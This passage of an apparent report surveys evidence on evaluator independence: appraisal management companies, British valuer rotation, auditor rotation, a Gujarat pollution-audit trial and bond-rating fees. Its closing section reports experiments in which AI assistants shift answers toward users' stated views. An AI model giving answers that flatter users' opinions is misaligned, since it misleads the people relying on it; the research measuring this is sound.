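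Shui and Murthy, who worked at FHFA, found a different pattern in later appraisals. They studied purchase appraisals submitted to one of the two mortgage companies between late 2012 and early 2016, excluding foreclosures and sales for less than the seller owed. About 3.7 million came through AMCs and 1.6 million did not.

AMC appraisals might differ from others because AMCs use different appraisers or handle different homes. Shui and Murthy therefore made a second comparison, limited to 4,504 appraisers who averaged at least 20 purchase appraisals a year through AMCs and at least 20 without them. The table shows both comparisons.

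| Measure | All appraisers, AMC | All appraisers, other | Same appraisers, AMC | Same appraisers, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value equals contract price | 26.4% | 22.7% | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Average amount above contract price | 2.2% | 2.4% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Extreme overvaluation | 1.05% | 0.81% | 0.89% | 0.79% |
| Error in rooms or floor area | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Average number of comparables | 5.4 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 4.9 |

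Extreme overvaluation means an appraised value at least 6% above the contract price. The reported shares look surprisingly low, since Ding and Nakamura found that 9% to 16% of appraisals in 2008 and 2009 were more than 5% above the contract price. The comparison between AMC and other appraisals may be more reliable than the shares.

Restricting the comparison to the same appraisers reduced the difference in exact matches from 3.7 points to 1.4. More than half of the original difference therefore came from which appraisers AMCs used or which homes those appraisers valued. The remaining difference could have causes other than the AMC, because homes were not randomly assigned to the two channels. For example, lenders that used AMCs may have had more borrowers whose mortgage insurance would cost more if the appraisal was slightly low.

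Shui and Murthy repeated the comparison across seasons and across areas with different numbers of AMCs. AMC appraisals always matched the price slightly more often than appraisals ordered without an AMC. Exact matches were less common where the most AMCs operated, but this was true for both kinds of appraisal, so the cause may have been the local housing market. Both kinds also matched the price more often in the busy second quarter. Shui and Murthy suggest that busier appraisers may take shortcuts, although earlier evidence on the number of comparables did not support that explanation for exact matches.

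Michael Simmons, a founder of an AMC, criticised the study in Appraisal Buzz. He objected to calling every value above the contract price an overvaluation, since that price is not necessarily what the house is worth. Two competent appraisers can also differ by 5%. This is a fair objection to treating the average excess over the price as bias, but it does not explain why exact matches were more common through AMCs.

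Simmons also asked why the results would differ when the same appraisers did both kinds of work, since any bias might be the appraiser's own. But if an intermediary reduces the pressure on appraisers, the same person should report more independently when working through one. Eriksen and colleagues found that appraisers treated their regular clients differently, which suggests that their behaviour depends on who orders the work.

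A more important limitation of the study is that, by 2012, the firewall rules applied whether or not an appraisal was ordered through an AMC. Shui and Murthy were therefore comparing a firewall run by an intermediary with one inside the lender. Their results suggest that an AMC added little or no independence to an existing firewall, but they cannot show what either arrangement achieved compared with letting loan officers choose appraisers.

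They also do not explain why AMCs' early advantage disappeared. Shui and Murthy suggest that AMCs may have become worse as they expanded, but their data come from different lenders and years. AMCs may also have become more willing to please lenders as they competed for business, but Shui and Murthy could not test this because they had no information about the relationships between AMCs and lenders.

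### Fees, revisions and local knowledge

Industry participants told GAO that AMCs generally charged lenders about what an appraiser would have charged directly and kept at least 30% of it. Appraisers argued that lower pay drove experienced people out of the profession and encouraged AMCs to choose whoever charged least. Simmons replied that many AMCs kept less than 30% and that an AMC should charge for its services on top of the appraiser's fee.

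Fee pressure was the most common concern in the National Association of Realtors' *2025 Appraisal Issues Survey* (2025), named by 48% of appraisers. Revision requests from AMCs concerned 35%, up from 28%. Some revisions correct mistakes, and the survey does not show how many requests were attempts to get a higher value. But Washington Mutual had allegedly used repeated requests for reconsideration to pressure appraisers, and today's rules still allow requests for explanations and factual corrections.

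A distant AMC may also choose an appraiser who does not know the area. The North Carolina Real Estate Commission's *Home Valuation Code of Conduct* reported that some appraisers had travelled from other states or tried to value homes without consulting the local database of sales. In laboratory experiments, appraisers relied more on someone else's number when they did not know the area. If the same happens in practice, an AMC that sends such an appraiser could increase the contract price's influence, even as it reduces contact with loan officers.

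The commission also found that some lenders owned all or part of the AMCs they used. The HVCC allowed this if the lender kept its loan staff away from the appraisal process. Even so, an affiliated AMC is less independent of the lender than one that could survive without the lender's business.

Shui and Murthy found no general difference in factual errors between AMC and other appraisals, so the complaints about quality may not apply to the industry as a whole. But they checked only for errors they could find in sales and property records, so they would miss an appraiser who recorded the right floor area but chose comparables from the wrong side of a main road.

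### Replacing the appraisal with an automated estimate

Some loans now avoid the problem because they don't require an appraisal. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can waive it when their property records and statistical models support the value. For some other loans, they require someone to inspect the property and collect data, but not to give an opinion of its value.

At the time of the HVCC, almost every home purchase involved an appraisal. The five largest lenders obtained one for 98% of the purchase mortgages in their data from 2009 and 2010, according to GAO's *Residential Appraisals*. By October 2025, appraisal waivers covered about 23% of all loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, including refinancing, according to Working RE's *2026 Market Update*. The share had reached almost half in 2021.

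The companies have also extended waivers to buyers with smaller down payments. In 2025, the maximum loan-to-value ratio for a waiver on a purchase rose from 80% to 90%, and the limit with a property inspection rose to 97% (Kuehner-Hebert, 2025, *FHFA Updates Enable Faster, Fairer Mortgages*). The Appraisal Institute (2025), a professional association for appraisers, reported that Fannie Mae's use of waivers for loans with loan-to-value ratios between 80% and 90% rose from about 2% in February to 17% in September. Loans that required an inspection but no appraisal were still uncommon in March 2026, ranging from 2% to 6.3% depending on the company and type of loan (Appraisal Institute, 2026).

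A lender cannot influence an automated estimate by threatening to hire someone else, because the estimate does not depend on winning future orders. It could still be biased if the model was trained on inflated appraisals. Kuehner-Hebert notes that a loan officer can order an appraisal if the property may have changed, and that a buyer can request one if the price seems too high.

Waivers also affect which homes appraisers value. A lender may not need an appraisal if a model's estimate supports the contract price, but may order one if it doesn't, and the appraiser's judgement could then decide whether the loan goes ahead. The remaining appraisals may therefore include a higher share of purchases where the contract price is doubtful and the pressure to confirm it is greatest.

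## Rotation: surveys of valuers, the British rule and evidence from auditing

The US reforms changed who could order an appraisal. In Britain, the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), which regulates its members, has instead limited how long a valuer (the British term for an appraiser) may keep valuing the same property.

The rule mainly concerns commercial property such as offices, shops and warehouses. Funds and companies hold these buildings for years and have them revalued every year, quarter or even month. There is usually no contract price, so the target is whatever figure suits the owner at the time. The owner and valuer may have worked together for a decade.

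### How owners press their valuers

After interviewing senior valuers in New Zealand, Levy and Schuck interviewed property executives at six large investors there for *The Influence of Clients on Valuations* (2000). Valuers commonly showed the client a draft before settling on a figure. The client could then correct a mistake about a lease or argue for a different value.

The clients also decided what the valuer saw. Some opened all their files, while others withheld earlier valuations and purchase contracts because they thought these might bias the valuer, a voluntary form of blinding. All six controlled enough property to offer a valuer years of work. Some had declined to renew a valuer's contract because the valuer would not use their preferred method. These decisions may have been fair judgements of competence, but other valuers could also take them as a warning.

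Levy and Schuck concluded from the valuers' accounts that the prospect of winning or losing work can change the figure a valuer reports but not what the valuer believes, while a client with expertise and better information can change the belief itself. Valuers who reported a figure they did not believe could tell themselves that it lay within a range of defensible values.

Five of the six clients already changed valuers every two or three years. They thought this improved the market's perception of their figures and stopped valuers from defending old valuations. The sixth thought rotation would only make values inconsistent. The five clients that rotated valuers had kept control over drafts, information and the choice of the next valuer.

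For *Appraiser behaviour and appraisal smoothing* (2002), Baum, Crosby and colleagues interviewed 20 fund managers and the heads of 11 valuation departments in Britain. *Means, Motive and Opportunity?* (Crosby, Lizieri and McAllister, 2009) reports that the valuers acknowledged changing some figures after draft meetings, mostly upwards. Managers whose bonuses depended on performance had reason to want high values, but a manager taking over a fund might want a low first valuation to make later growth look better.

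Borrowers can influence a valuation by choosing who does it. Crosby, Hughes and Murdoch (2004), in *Influences on secured lending property valuations in the UK*, examined 31 court cases over alleged negligence by valuers in commercial lending. The borrower had helped select or appoint the valuer in 19 of them, and a broker had in another five. Loans that end in court are not typical, so borrowers and brokers may be involved less often in other loans.

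### What valuers can and cannot report about themselves

Survey answers depend on whom the question is about. Crosby and colleagues report that more than 80% of the US appraisers in a 1997 survey by Smolen and Hambleton believed other appraisers would change a value under pressure. When Kinnard, Lenk and Worzala gave appraisers a hypothetical case and asked what they would do themselves, 41% said they would revise the figure. The two surveys used different samples and questions, so the gap does not measure how many appraisers were hiding what they would do. But the business valuers in Broekema and colleagues' experiment also saw bias in the other side's valuer more readily than in themselves.

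The British survey of commercial lending had a similar result. A significant minority of its 152 valuers felt that borrowers or brokers had put improper pressure on them, but valuers generally said they had resisted it.

Clients and valuers both described the draft meetings, and neither had an obvious reason to invent them, so the interviews are good evidence of how clients put pressure on valuers. They are poor evidence of how much values change as a result, because valuers who admit to changing a figure under pressure risk discipline or a lawsuit, and those who were influenced without noticing cannot report it. Surveys are therefore likely to understate influence, though valuers may also remember an outrageous client more readily than ordinary ones, which would lead surveys to overstate it.

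The fall in British property prices in 2007 allowed a test of client influence that did not rely on anyone's account, because different owners wanted valuations to err in different directions. Open-ended funds, whose investors can cash in their units at the latest valuation, needed values to fall quickly. Suppose such a fund's buildings are valued at £100 million but would sell for only £90 million. If investors with 30% of the units leave, they take £30 million, and the remaining 70% share £60 million instead of £63 million. Closed-end funds do not have to buy back units, but they wanted values to fall slowly because many had borrowed heavily and would breach their loan terms if values fell too far.

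Crosby, Devaney and colleagues, in *Can Institutional Investors Bias Real Estate Portfolio Appraisals?*, compared changes in the value of 10,979 properties from mid-2007 to mid-2009, allowing for each property's market segment, size and initial yield, a rough sign of its quality. In the last quarter of 2007, when withdrawals from open-ended funds peaked, the values of those funds' properties fell by about 1 percentage point more than the values of insurance companies' properties, while those of closed-end funds' properties fell by about 2 points less.

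Both differences are in the direction the owners wanted. They are harder to interpret as bias, because prices were falling and the open-ended funds may have been pushing their valuers towards more accurate valuations. Crosby and colleagues expected the gaps to close once better evidence of prices arrived, but did not find this. The funds may have owned buildings that differed in ways not recorded in the data.

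Rotation would not obviously have helped here, because the owner would have had the same needs whether its valuer had been appointed in 1997 or in October 2007.

### Why the RICS review chose rotation

RICS had considered the problem before. After the interviews with fund managers, it commissioned a report from Sir Bryan Carsberg, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading, and the report appeared in 2002. RICS allowed draft meetings, which can catch real mistakes, but required valuers to keep a record of them. It also came to recommend, but not require, changing valuers at least every seven years.

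The next review, led by Peter Pereira Gray, who ran the investment division of the Wellcome charitable foundation, went further. *Independent Review of Real Estate Investment Valuations* (Pereira Gray, 2021), published in January 2022, drew on eight roundtables and 182 written responses, 90% of them from RICS members. Pereira Gray heard of valuers who had served the same client for surprisingly long periods, and of fees that depended on how much a property's value had changed.

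The main alternative to rotation was to separate valuation from the other services that large property firms sell. A firm that also earns fees from a client's sales and lettings has more to lose by displeasing that client. Britain's accounting regulator had already told the largest audit firms to separate auditing from consulting by 2024, and Pereira Gray wrote that this had made him lean towards doing the same for valuers.

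Pereira Gray decided against separating valuers in large firms from the colleagues who negotiate deals, because valuers learn about current deals from them. Neil Crosby had used the same argument in 2002. He cited research from Canada, where valuers worked separately, which found that valuations lagged the market by up to nine months (GlobeSt, *Calls for valuation reform met with limited changes*, 2002). Pereira Gray noted that the large firms had argued most strongly for staying together. The UK chairman of one of them, CBRE, was on his advisory group.

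He had left valuers inside these firms, so he thought rotation was essential to ensure that relationships "do not become too cosy". He suggested a limit of nine years for a firm, or five where outside investors relied on the valuation. But he doubted that rotation alone would produce better valuations, and supported it partly because it would make the process look better. He therefore proposed it as part of a package that included compliance officers inside firms and a panel to check the quality of valuations.

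### The rule since May 2024

RICS published the new rule in October 2023, and it took effect on 1 May 2024. RICS sets three limits:

- The responsible valuer, the named person who accepts responsibility for the valuation, may value a property for no more than five years.
- The firm may do so for no more than ten years, and no single engagement may exceed five.
- After rotating off, they must wait at least three years before returning.

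Years before 2024 count toward the limit, so a firm that had valued an office block since 2012 was already over it when the rule began. A transition period until 30 April 2026 let the firm finish an existing engagement or arrange an orderly handover.

The rule covers valuations for takeovers, investment funds and the accounts of large or listed companies. It excludes valuations for lenders, including mortgage valuations, for which the seven-year recommendation still applies. The rule therefore doesn't cover the British valuations most similar to the US appraisals for which the evidence of bias is strongest.

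RICS had consulted on a stricter version. In its reasons for the final rule, RICS (2023) reports that 65% of respondents supported the rotation policy at least partly, but only 8% supported it fully. The table shows the main changes.

| Subject | Consultation draft | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for a firm | Five years, plus three after a review of its service | Ten years |
| Break before returning | Five years | Three years |
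| What the limit applies to | The client | The property |
| Investment property owned by local authorities | Included | Exempt |

Many objections were about cost and choice. One asset manager called retendering and bringing in new valuers "a significant cost", but a valuation firm said it knew of a number of clients who already rotated every three years, and that the cost was not considered material. The shortage of large firms was a more serious problem. In 2008, five firms produced over 80% of the valuations in a leading monthly index of British property. If the limit had applied to a client and all its related companies, a large investor that used several of those firms might have had to dismiss them all at once.

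RICS also asked how long property cycles last, since valuers face the most pressure when prices are changing quickly. Its chief economist's contacts suggested 10 to 14 years, depending on the measure. RICS thought this could justify a slightly longer limit, although a firm that stays ten years may serve through most of a boom and the fall that follows.

Public bodies argued that they had less reason to want a false figure. Their valuations seldom lead to a purchase or sale, and auditors already examine them. Local authorities also worried about the cost of tendering. Some use their own staff as valuers, which one valuation firm saw as an obvious conflict of interest. Another valuer saw no reason to treat a council's investment property differently from a private owner's. RICS exempted the public sector anyway, and later reaffirmed the exemption after a working group reconsidered it. It does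 intend to apply the rule to local government pension funds, but not before about 2028.

A firm can exceed the limits if the client cannot find another competent valuer. The firm must notify RICS before accepting the work, but does not need RICS's approval. Cost, convenience and a client's preference for continuity are not valid reasons for exceeding the limits.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study of how the rule has affected valuations. The transition ended only that April, so there has been little time for one. RICS looked at audit rotation, the obvious comparison, but reached no firm conclusion about its benefits.

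### What happened when auditors had to rotate

Government rules requiring companies to change auditors are much older than the rules for valuers. Researchers cannot observe the quality of an audit directly, so they often look at accruals, the income and costs that a company records before any cash changes hands. Managers can use accruals to make profits look better, and unusually large accruals for a company's size and sales suggest that the auditor let them do so.

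Italy has required listed companies to change audit firm every nine years since 1975. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, compared the years around a change with other years. Outgoing firms charged 7% more than normal in their final year. Incoming firms charged 16% less in their first year, although they worked 17% more hours. They later raised their fees by more than enough to recover the discount. The quality of reported profits was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years.

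Another Italian study found a benefit towards the end of the nine years. The law originally divided this period into three terms, so an audit firm could hope for reappointment after the first and second but not after the third. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016) found that auditors were stricter about accruals in the third term, as the appraisal model predicts when the evaluator has no future fees to lose.

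The third term is also when the auditor knows the company best. If audits improve steadily with experience, we would see both Italian results, weak early years and strong late ones, even if the approaching deadline had no effect. Rotation would then be harmful, because it would keep sending companies back to the weak years.

Spain's experience separates the two explanations a little better. A 1988 law set a nine-year limit, but Spain dropped it in 1995, before it had forced any firm out. Ruiz-Barbadillo, Gómez-Aguilar and Carrera (2009), in *Does Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation Enhance Auditor Independence?*, compared audits of financially distressed companies before and after the repeal. They found no evidence that, while the limit was in force, auditors were more willing to warn that a company might fail. The comparison tests only the prospect of rotation, and auditors may not worry about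 a limit that is years away.

South Korea did enforce its rule, which required companies to change audit firm every six years from 2006 to 2010. *The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality and Audit Fees* (Kwon, Lim and Simnett, 2014) compared companies forced to change auditor with those that changed voluntarily and those that had long-serving auditors before the rule. Accruals did not differ significantly. Companies forced to change paid higher audit fees than before the rule, but audit fees and hours also rose for companies that kept their auditor, so rotation was probably not the only cause.

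The European Union has required rotation since June 2016, normally after ten years, or up to twenty if the company puts the audit out to tender. The effect of rotation is hard to isolate because the same reform restricted the other services auditors could sell their clients, and transitional rules spread the first compulsory changes over several years.

Overall, the evidence that changing firms improves audits is weak. Studies find drawbacks more consistently than benefits, although accruals are a crude measure and could miss a modest improvement in independence.

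#### Changing the person instead of the firm

Many countries also limit how long one partner may lead a company's audit, usually to about five years. The audit firm stays, along with its files and most of its staff.

Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, used an unusually direct measure of audit quality from China, the corrections that auditors required to a company's draft accounts. Corrections were more frequent in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The new partner may have noticed problems the old one had stopped seeing. The departing partner may have required more corrections because a colleague was about to read the file, a benefit that a permanent appointment would not produce.

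Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, studied US partners using data from the audit regulator. On average, audit quality did not decline over a partner's five-year term, and they found little sign that a new partner brought a useful fresh view. The Chinese measure is closer to what auditors do. The US study covers a market where firms appear to plan carefully for each handover. Partner rotation may help where ordinary supervision is weaker, but evidence from two countries is not enough to establish that.

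### A fresh view or lost knowledge

The same trade-off appears in a simple model of repeated valuations by Quan and Quigley, which Baum and colleagues describe. A valuer combines current evidence from the market with the previous valuation:

new value = α × market evidence + (1 − α) × previous value

The weight *α* should be high when the evidence is reliable. Suppose the previous value was £10 million, recent sales suggest £9 million, and *α* is 0.4. The valuer reports £9.6 million. If the evidence stays the same, the next valuation will be £9.36 million, so the reported value takes several rounds to get close to £9 million. A new valuer who has never seen the old value would report £9 million at once.

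If the sales were forced and the building is really worth £9.8 million, the valuer who remembered the old figure is closer than the newcomer. Using the previous value is sensible when evidence is poor, but it is a fault when valuers keep it to avoid admitting a mistake. Some valuers probably do keep it for that reason. In October 1998, during the Russian debt crisis, British valuers left more than 80% of monthly valuations unchanged, compared with an average of 69%.

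New valuers seem to feel less bound by old figures. The Irish Times' *Auditing the art and science of valuation* reported that, according to research by Baum and colleagues, a change of firm was an opportunity to lower the predecessor's values. But the client can give the old valuation to the new valuer, just as a user can paste an old answer into a new conversation with an AI assistant. To get a fresh view, the client would have to withhold the old figure while still passing on the leases and floor plans, and the British rule does not require this.

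Rotation probably loses less knowledge in valuation than in auditing. An auditor has to learn how a whole company keeps its books, whereas much of what a valuer needs is in the leases or visible on an inspection. The exceptions are specialised buildings and markets that only a few people know.

The British rule changes incentives less than its ten-year limit suggests. When only the responsible valuer changes, the firm keeps the client and the fees. Even when the firm has to leave, it can return after three years, so it still has a reason to please the client. And because the limit applies to each property separately, the firm may not lose any income. An owner with five similar buildings and five valuation firms could comply by moving each firm to the next building every ten years, and every firm would still have one building to value for the same client. In the US mortgage data, too, appraisers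 reached the contract price slightly more often for their regular clients, even though those clients brought them a different house each time.

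## Changing who selects and pays: a randomised trial and the bond-rating record

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, but no audit firm could inspect the same factory for more than three years in a row. Despite this rotation rule, by 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable.

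The regulator then let four economists change how some factories got their auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the two-year experiment, which randomly assigned the rules under which auditors did their ordinary work. None of the studies of the US or British reforms could assign rules at random.

### Audits that cost less than the measurements

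An auditor visited each factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its waste water and boiler smoke, and reported to the regulator. The factory wanted readings below the legal limit. An auditor who filed false reports could lose their certificate.

Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, or roughly $480. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. At these prices, some auditors were probably inventing readings instead of taking them.

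The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random half, the treatment group, used a new system in 2009 and 2010, while the control group kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central pool of money, raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
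- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked factories in the control group. Those rechecks affected nobody's pay, but they let Duflo and colleagues compare the auditors' honesty under the two systems.

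### Readings just below the limit

Under the old system, false reporting was clearest in the readings for particles in boiler smoke, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, and 7% above it. Rechecks found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

The rechecks did not also cluster below the limit, as they would have if factories had adjusted their equipment to stay just within the law or if the regulator had set a limit that most could just meet.

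The table gives the shares for all pollutants that Duflo and colleagues' estimates imply.

| Share of readings | Old system, auditors | Old system, rechecks | New system, auditors | New system, rechecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or below the limit | 84.5% | 55.7% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 36.7% | 9.7% | 17.9% | 9.4% |

Auditors overstated the share of readings within the limit by about 29 percentage points under the old system and about 5 under the new one. They still reported too many readings just below the limit, so the new system did not end false reporting.

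About 30% of the factories filed no report in a given year, a similar share in both groups. The dirtiest factories may have been the least likely to file. Adjusting for differences between the factories that filed and those that did not reduced the estimated fall in false compliance from 23 points to 19.

Factories in the treatment group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant.

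The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. These factories had the most reason to reduce pollution because the regulator threatened closure or disconnected the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The estimated average reduction depends partly on a few control factories with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

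### Which part of the package worked?

Every factory in the treatment group got a randomly assigned auditor, central payment and rechecks together, so the trial cannot show how much each measure contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test the measures separately, and doubted that some would work alone. Factories that could still choose their auditor would look for a lenient one even if someone else paid, and an assigned auditor could accept a bribe if nobody rechecked the readings.

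In the threshold model of appraisal, random assignment and central payment lower *L*, the appraiser's loss from disappointing the client, and rechecks raise *k*, the appraiser's loss from distorting the appraisal.

There is some separate evidence that the accuracy bonus had an effect. Reported pollution in the treatment group fell gradually during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no such jump in the control group. But the bonus was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Auditors saw how the accuracy formula scored their first-year readings, and the number of audit firms working in the treatment group rose from 18 to 27.

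The evidence for rechecks is more tentative. When the colleges began rechecking control factories, audit firms that had recently been rechecked started reporting more accurately at other control factories. They may have realised that someone could check their readings there too.

Higher pay probably did little by itself. Duflo and colleagues estimate that a proper audit cost the auditor 26,000 rupees more than an invented one, while the new fee was 21,000 rupees higher than the old one. The average auditor therefore made less profit from an honest audit under the new system than from an invented one under the old.

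The new system also did more than bring in better auditors. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked in both groups, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a treatment factory than at a control factory. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings with the rechecks, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

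### What Gujarat kept

The blogger gulzar05 (2015) called the old system a straw man because few people would expect auditors chosen and paid by factories to be honest. Some Indian states already assigned independent auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings. The criticism is fair if the question is whether the old system was bad, but the trial also measured how much false reporting a practical reform could remove, which people could not have worked out from common sense.

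Gujarat adopted much of the package across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, so neither the factory nor the regulator can choose them, and factories pay a fixed price. 3ie, which funded the trial, adds that academic auditors were to recheck the auditors' work. Neither organisation mentions the accuracy bonus as part of the permanent scheme.

The wider scheme has had problems. CAG's *Other important issues*, a 2022 chapter from India's government auditor, reviews 26 environmental audits from 2017 to 2019. Some air readings did not match the regulator's own inspections or the factories' continuous monitors. Only six audits calculated the total pollution emitted, and five of those got it wrong. Emissions vary from day to day, so the mismatches do not prove dishonesty. The review also included refineries and power stations, which were much larger than the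 factories in the trial, and it did not compare the scheme with the old system. Still, it suggests that random assignment cannot make up for a regulator that fails to follow up on poor reports.

National rules issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment. But they leave fees to later guidelines, and another clause lets auditors accept work assigned by a project's owner. If owners can use that clause to choose their auditor, it could bring back the old conflict of interest. According to the National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*, the government chose the council in March 2026 to run the national scheme, and application forms for auditors had not yet been released.

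### When Standard & Poor's began charging issuers

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. They originally sold their ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

The four-year gap provides a rare test of whether ratings depend on who pays, because both agencies rated the same bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used Moody's ratings as the benchmark for S&P's. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging them too, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances would not explain this, since it should have raised both agencies' ratings.

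The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, saving an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised ratings only where it had more reason to please the issuer, because the bond was likely to bring higher fees or the issuer had more to gain from a better rating.

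That pattern makes payment a convincing explanation, but the comparison does not show which ratings were more accurate. S&P's earlier ratings might have been too harsh, or issuers might have shared more information once they were paying. Both explanations are less likely because they would have to apply mainly to the bonds with the greatest conflicts of interest.

Default records offer a more direct test of accuracy. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with an agency received better ratings than similar companies but did not default less often. Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for those companies' bonds. Like the appraisal data on regular clients, this suggests that repeat business affects evaluations even when the form of payment stays the same.

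#### Investors can want high ratings too

Even if issuers' money raises ratings, going back to charging investors may not fix the problem, because investors do not always want the most accurate rating. Regulations let banks and insurers hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so an investor may prefer a risky bond that pays high interest and has a rating that is too high. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields.

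Ownership can create a similar conflict. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of Moody's between 2001 and 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's rated the bonds of important companies in these shareholders' portfolios more favourably than S&P did. Changing who pays the fee would not remove this influence.

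The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends charging issuers for ratings. It points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This shows that the ratings contained information, but an agency could rank every security correctly and still rate all of them too highly. Inflated appraisals can likewise distinguish an expensive house from a cheap one.

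### Shopping for a rating

An issuer that can choose among agencies may get an inflated rating even if every agency is honest. It asks several for a preliminary opinion, then hires the one whose opinion is most favourable, and the public never sees the other opinions.

Suppose each agency is equally likely to rate a bond one grade too high, correctly, or one grade too low, and that their errors are independent. If one agency is chosen at random, its rating will be right on average. But if the issuer consults three and publishes the highest rating, that rating has a 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, chance of being too high, and will be two thirds of a grade too high on average. Agencies that know issuers shop this way also have a reason to become more lenient.

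In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, whose investigation also led to the HVCC, reached an agreement that required the rating agencies to charge upfront. An agency could then earn something even if the issuer disliked its opinion. This reduced the agencies' incentive to please issuers, but an issuer could still choose which agency to hire for the final rating.

In May 2010 the Senate voted for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have created a board to choose which agency gave each structured security its first rating. A structured security is a bond backed by a pool of loans such as mortgages. The final Dodd-Frank Act instead required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to study the idea before deciding whether to adopt it. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion in 2013, but did not adopt the system.

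### Could lenders assign appraisers at random?

The Gujarat trial strengthens the case for going beyond the 2009 appraisal code, which still let the lender or its appraisal management company choose the appraiser. Random assignment would prevent anyone from rewarding an appraiser with the next order and stop lenders from favouring appraisers who are naturally generous.

The trial also eliminated most of the false reports without blinding the auditors, who knew the legal limit throughout, just as appraisers know the contract price. Knowing the target figure therefore need not cause much bias once the incentives change. But an auditor who writes 140 when the instrument shows 300 probably knows the report is false. An appraiser choosing between comparables can favour those that support the contract price without noticing, so changing the incentives might remove less of the bias in appraisals.

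Rechecking appraisals would also be harder. A second pollution reading tests the first fairly directly, but two honest appraisers can disagree about the same house. Suppose honest pairs of appraisals typically differ by 10%, in either direction. One recheck could not reveal that an appraiser inflates values by 4%. Over 25 rechecks, the uncertainty in the average would fall to 10% ÷ √25, or 2%, which is just enough to detect a 4% bias. At Gujarat's rate of one recheck in five, that would take 125 appraisals. At the 2017 fee of $450, the rechecks would add about $90 to the cost of each appraisal. The second appraiser would also have to work without seeing the contract price, because otherwise both values might be biased in the same direction.

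Random assignment could also send appraisers to areas they do not know, where they may rely more on the contract price. A lottery limited to qualified local appraisers would avoid most of this problem. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an evaluator needs time to learn about the client. Longer assignments would also suit the complicated commercial buildings that British valuers revalue.

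Central payment probably matters less for home appraisals, where the fee is already flat. The bond-rating evidence suggests that simply finding a new payer may not be enough. Fannie Mae has an interest in accurate appraisals, but it also earns money by buying more loans. If it chose the appraisers, they might learn what it preferred. Assigning them by lottery would avoid giving it that influence.

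## Experiments on whether assistants follow the user's view

An AI assistant without a memory feature keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so researchers can ask it the same question twice, once with the user's opinion and once without. Over many questions, any consistent difference in the answers comes from the opinion. An appraiser can't forget a first valuation before reading the sales contract and valuing the house again, so Eriksen and colleagues had to compare two different appraisers with different clients.

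This matched-prompt design goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023), which tested five assistants and found that users' stated views influenced the assistants' answers.

These experiments usually compare how often an assistant gives an answer with and without the user endorsing it. For example, if an assistant gives a particular wrong answer 5% of the time when the user offers no opinion and 35% of the time when the user says they believe that answer, the user's opinion has raised the rate by 30 percentage points.

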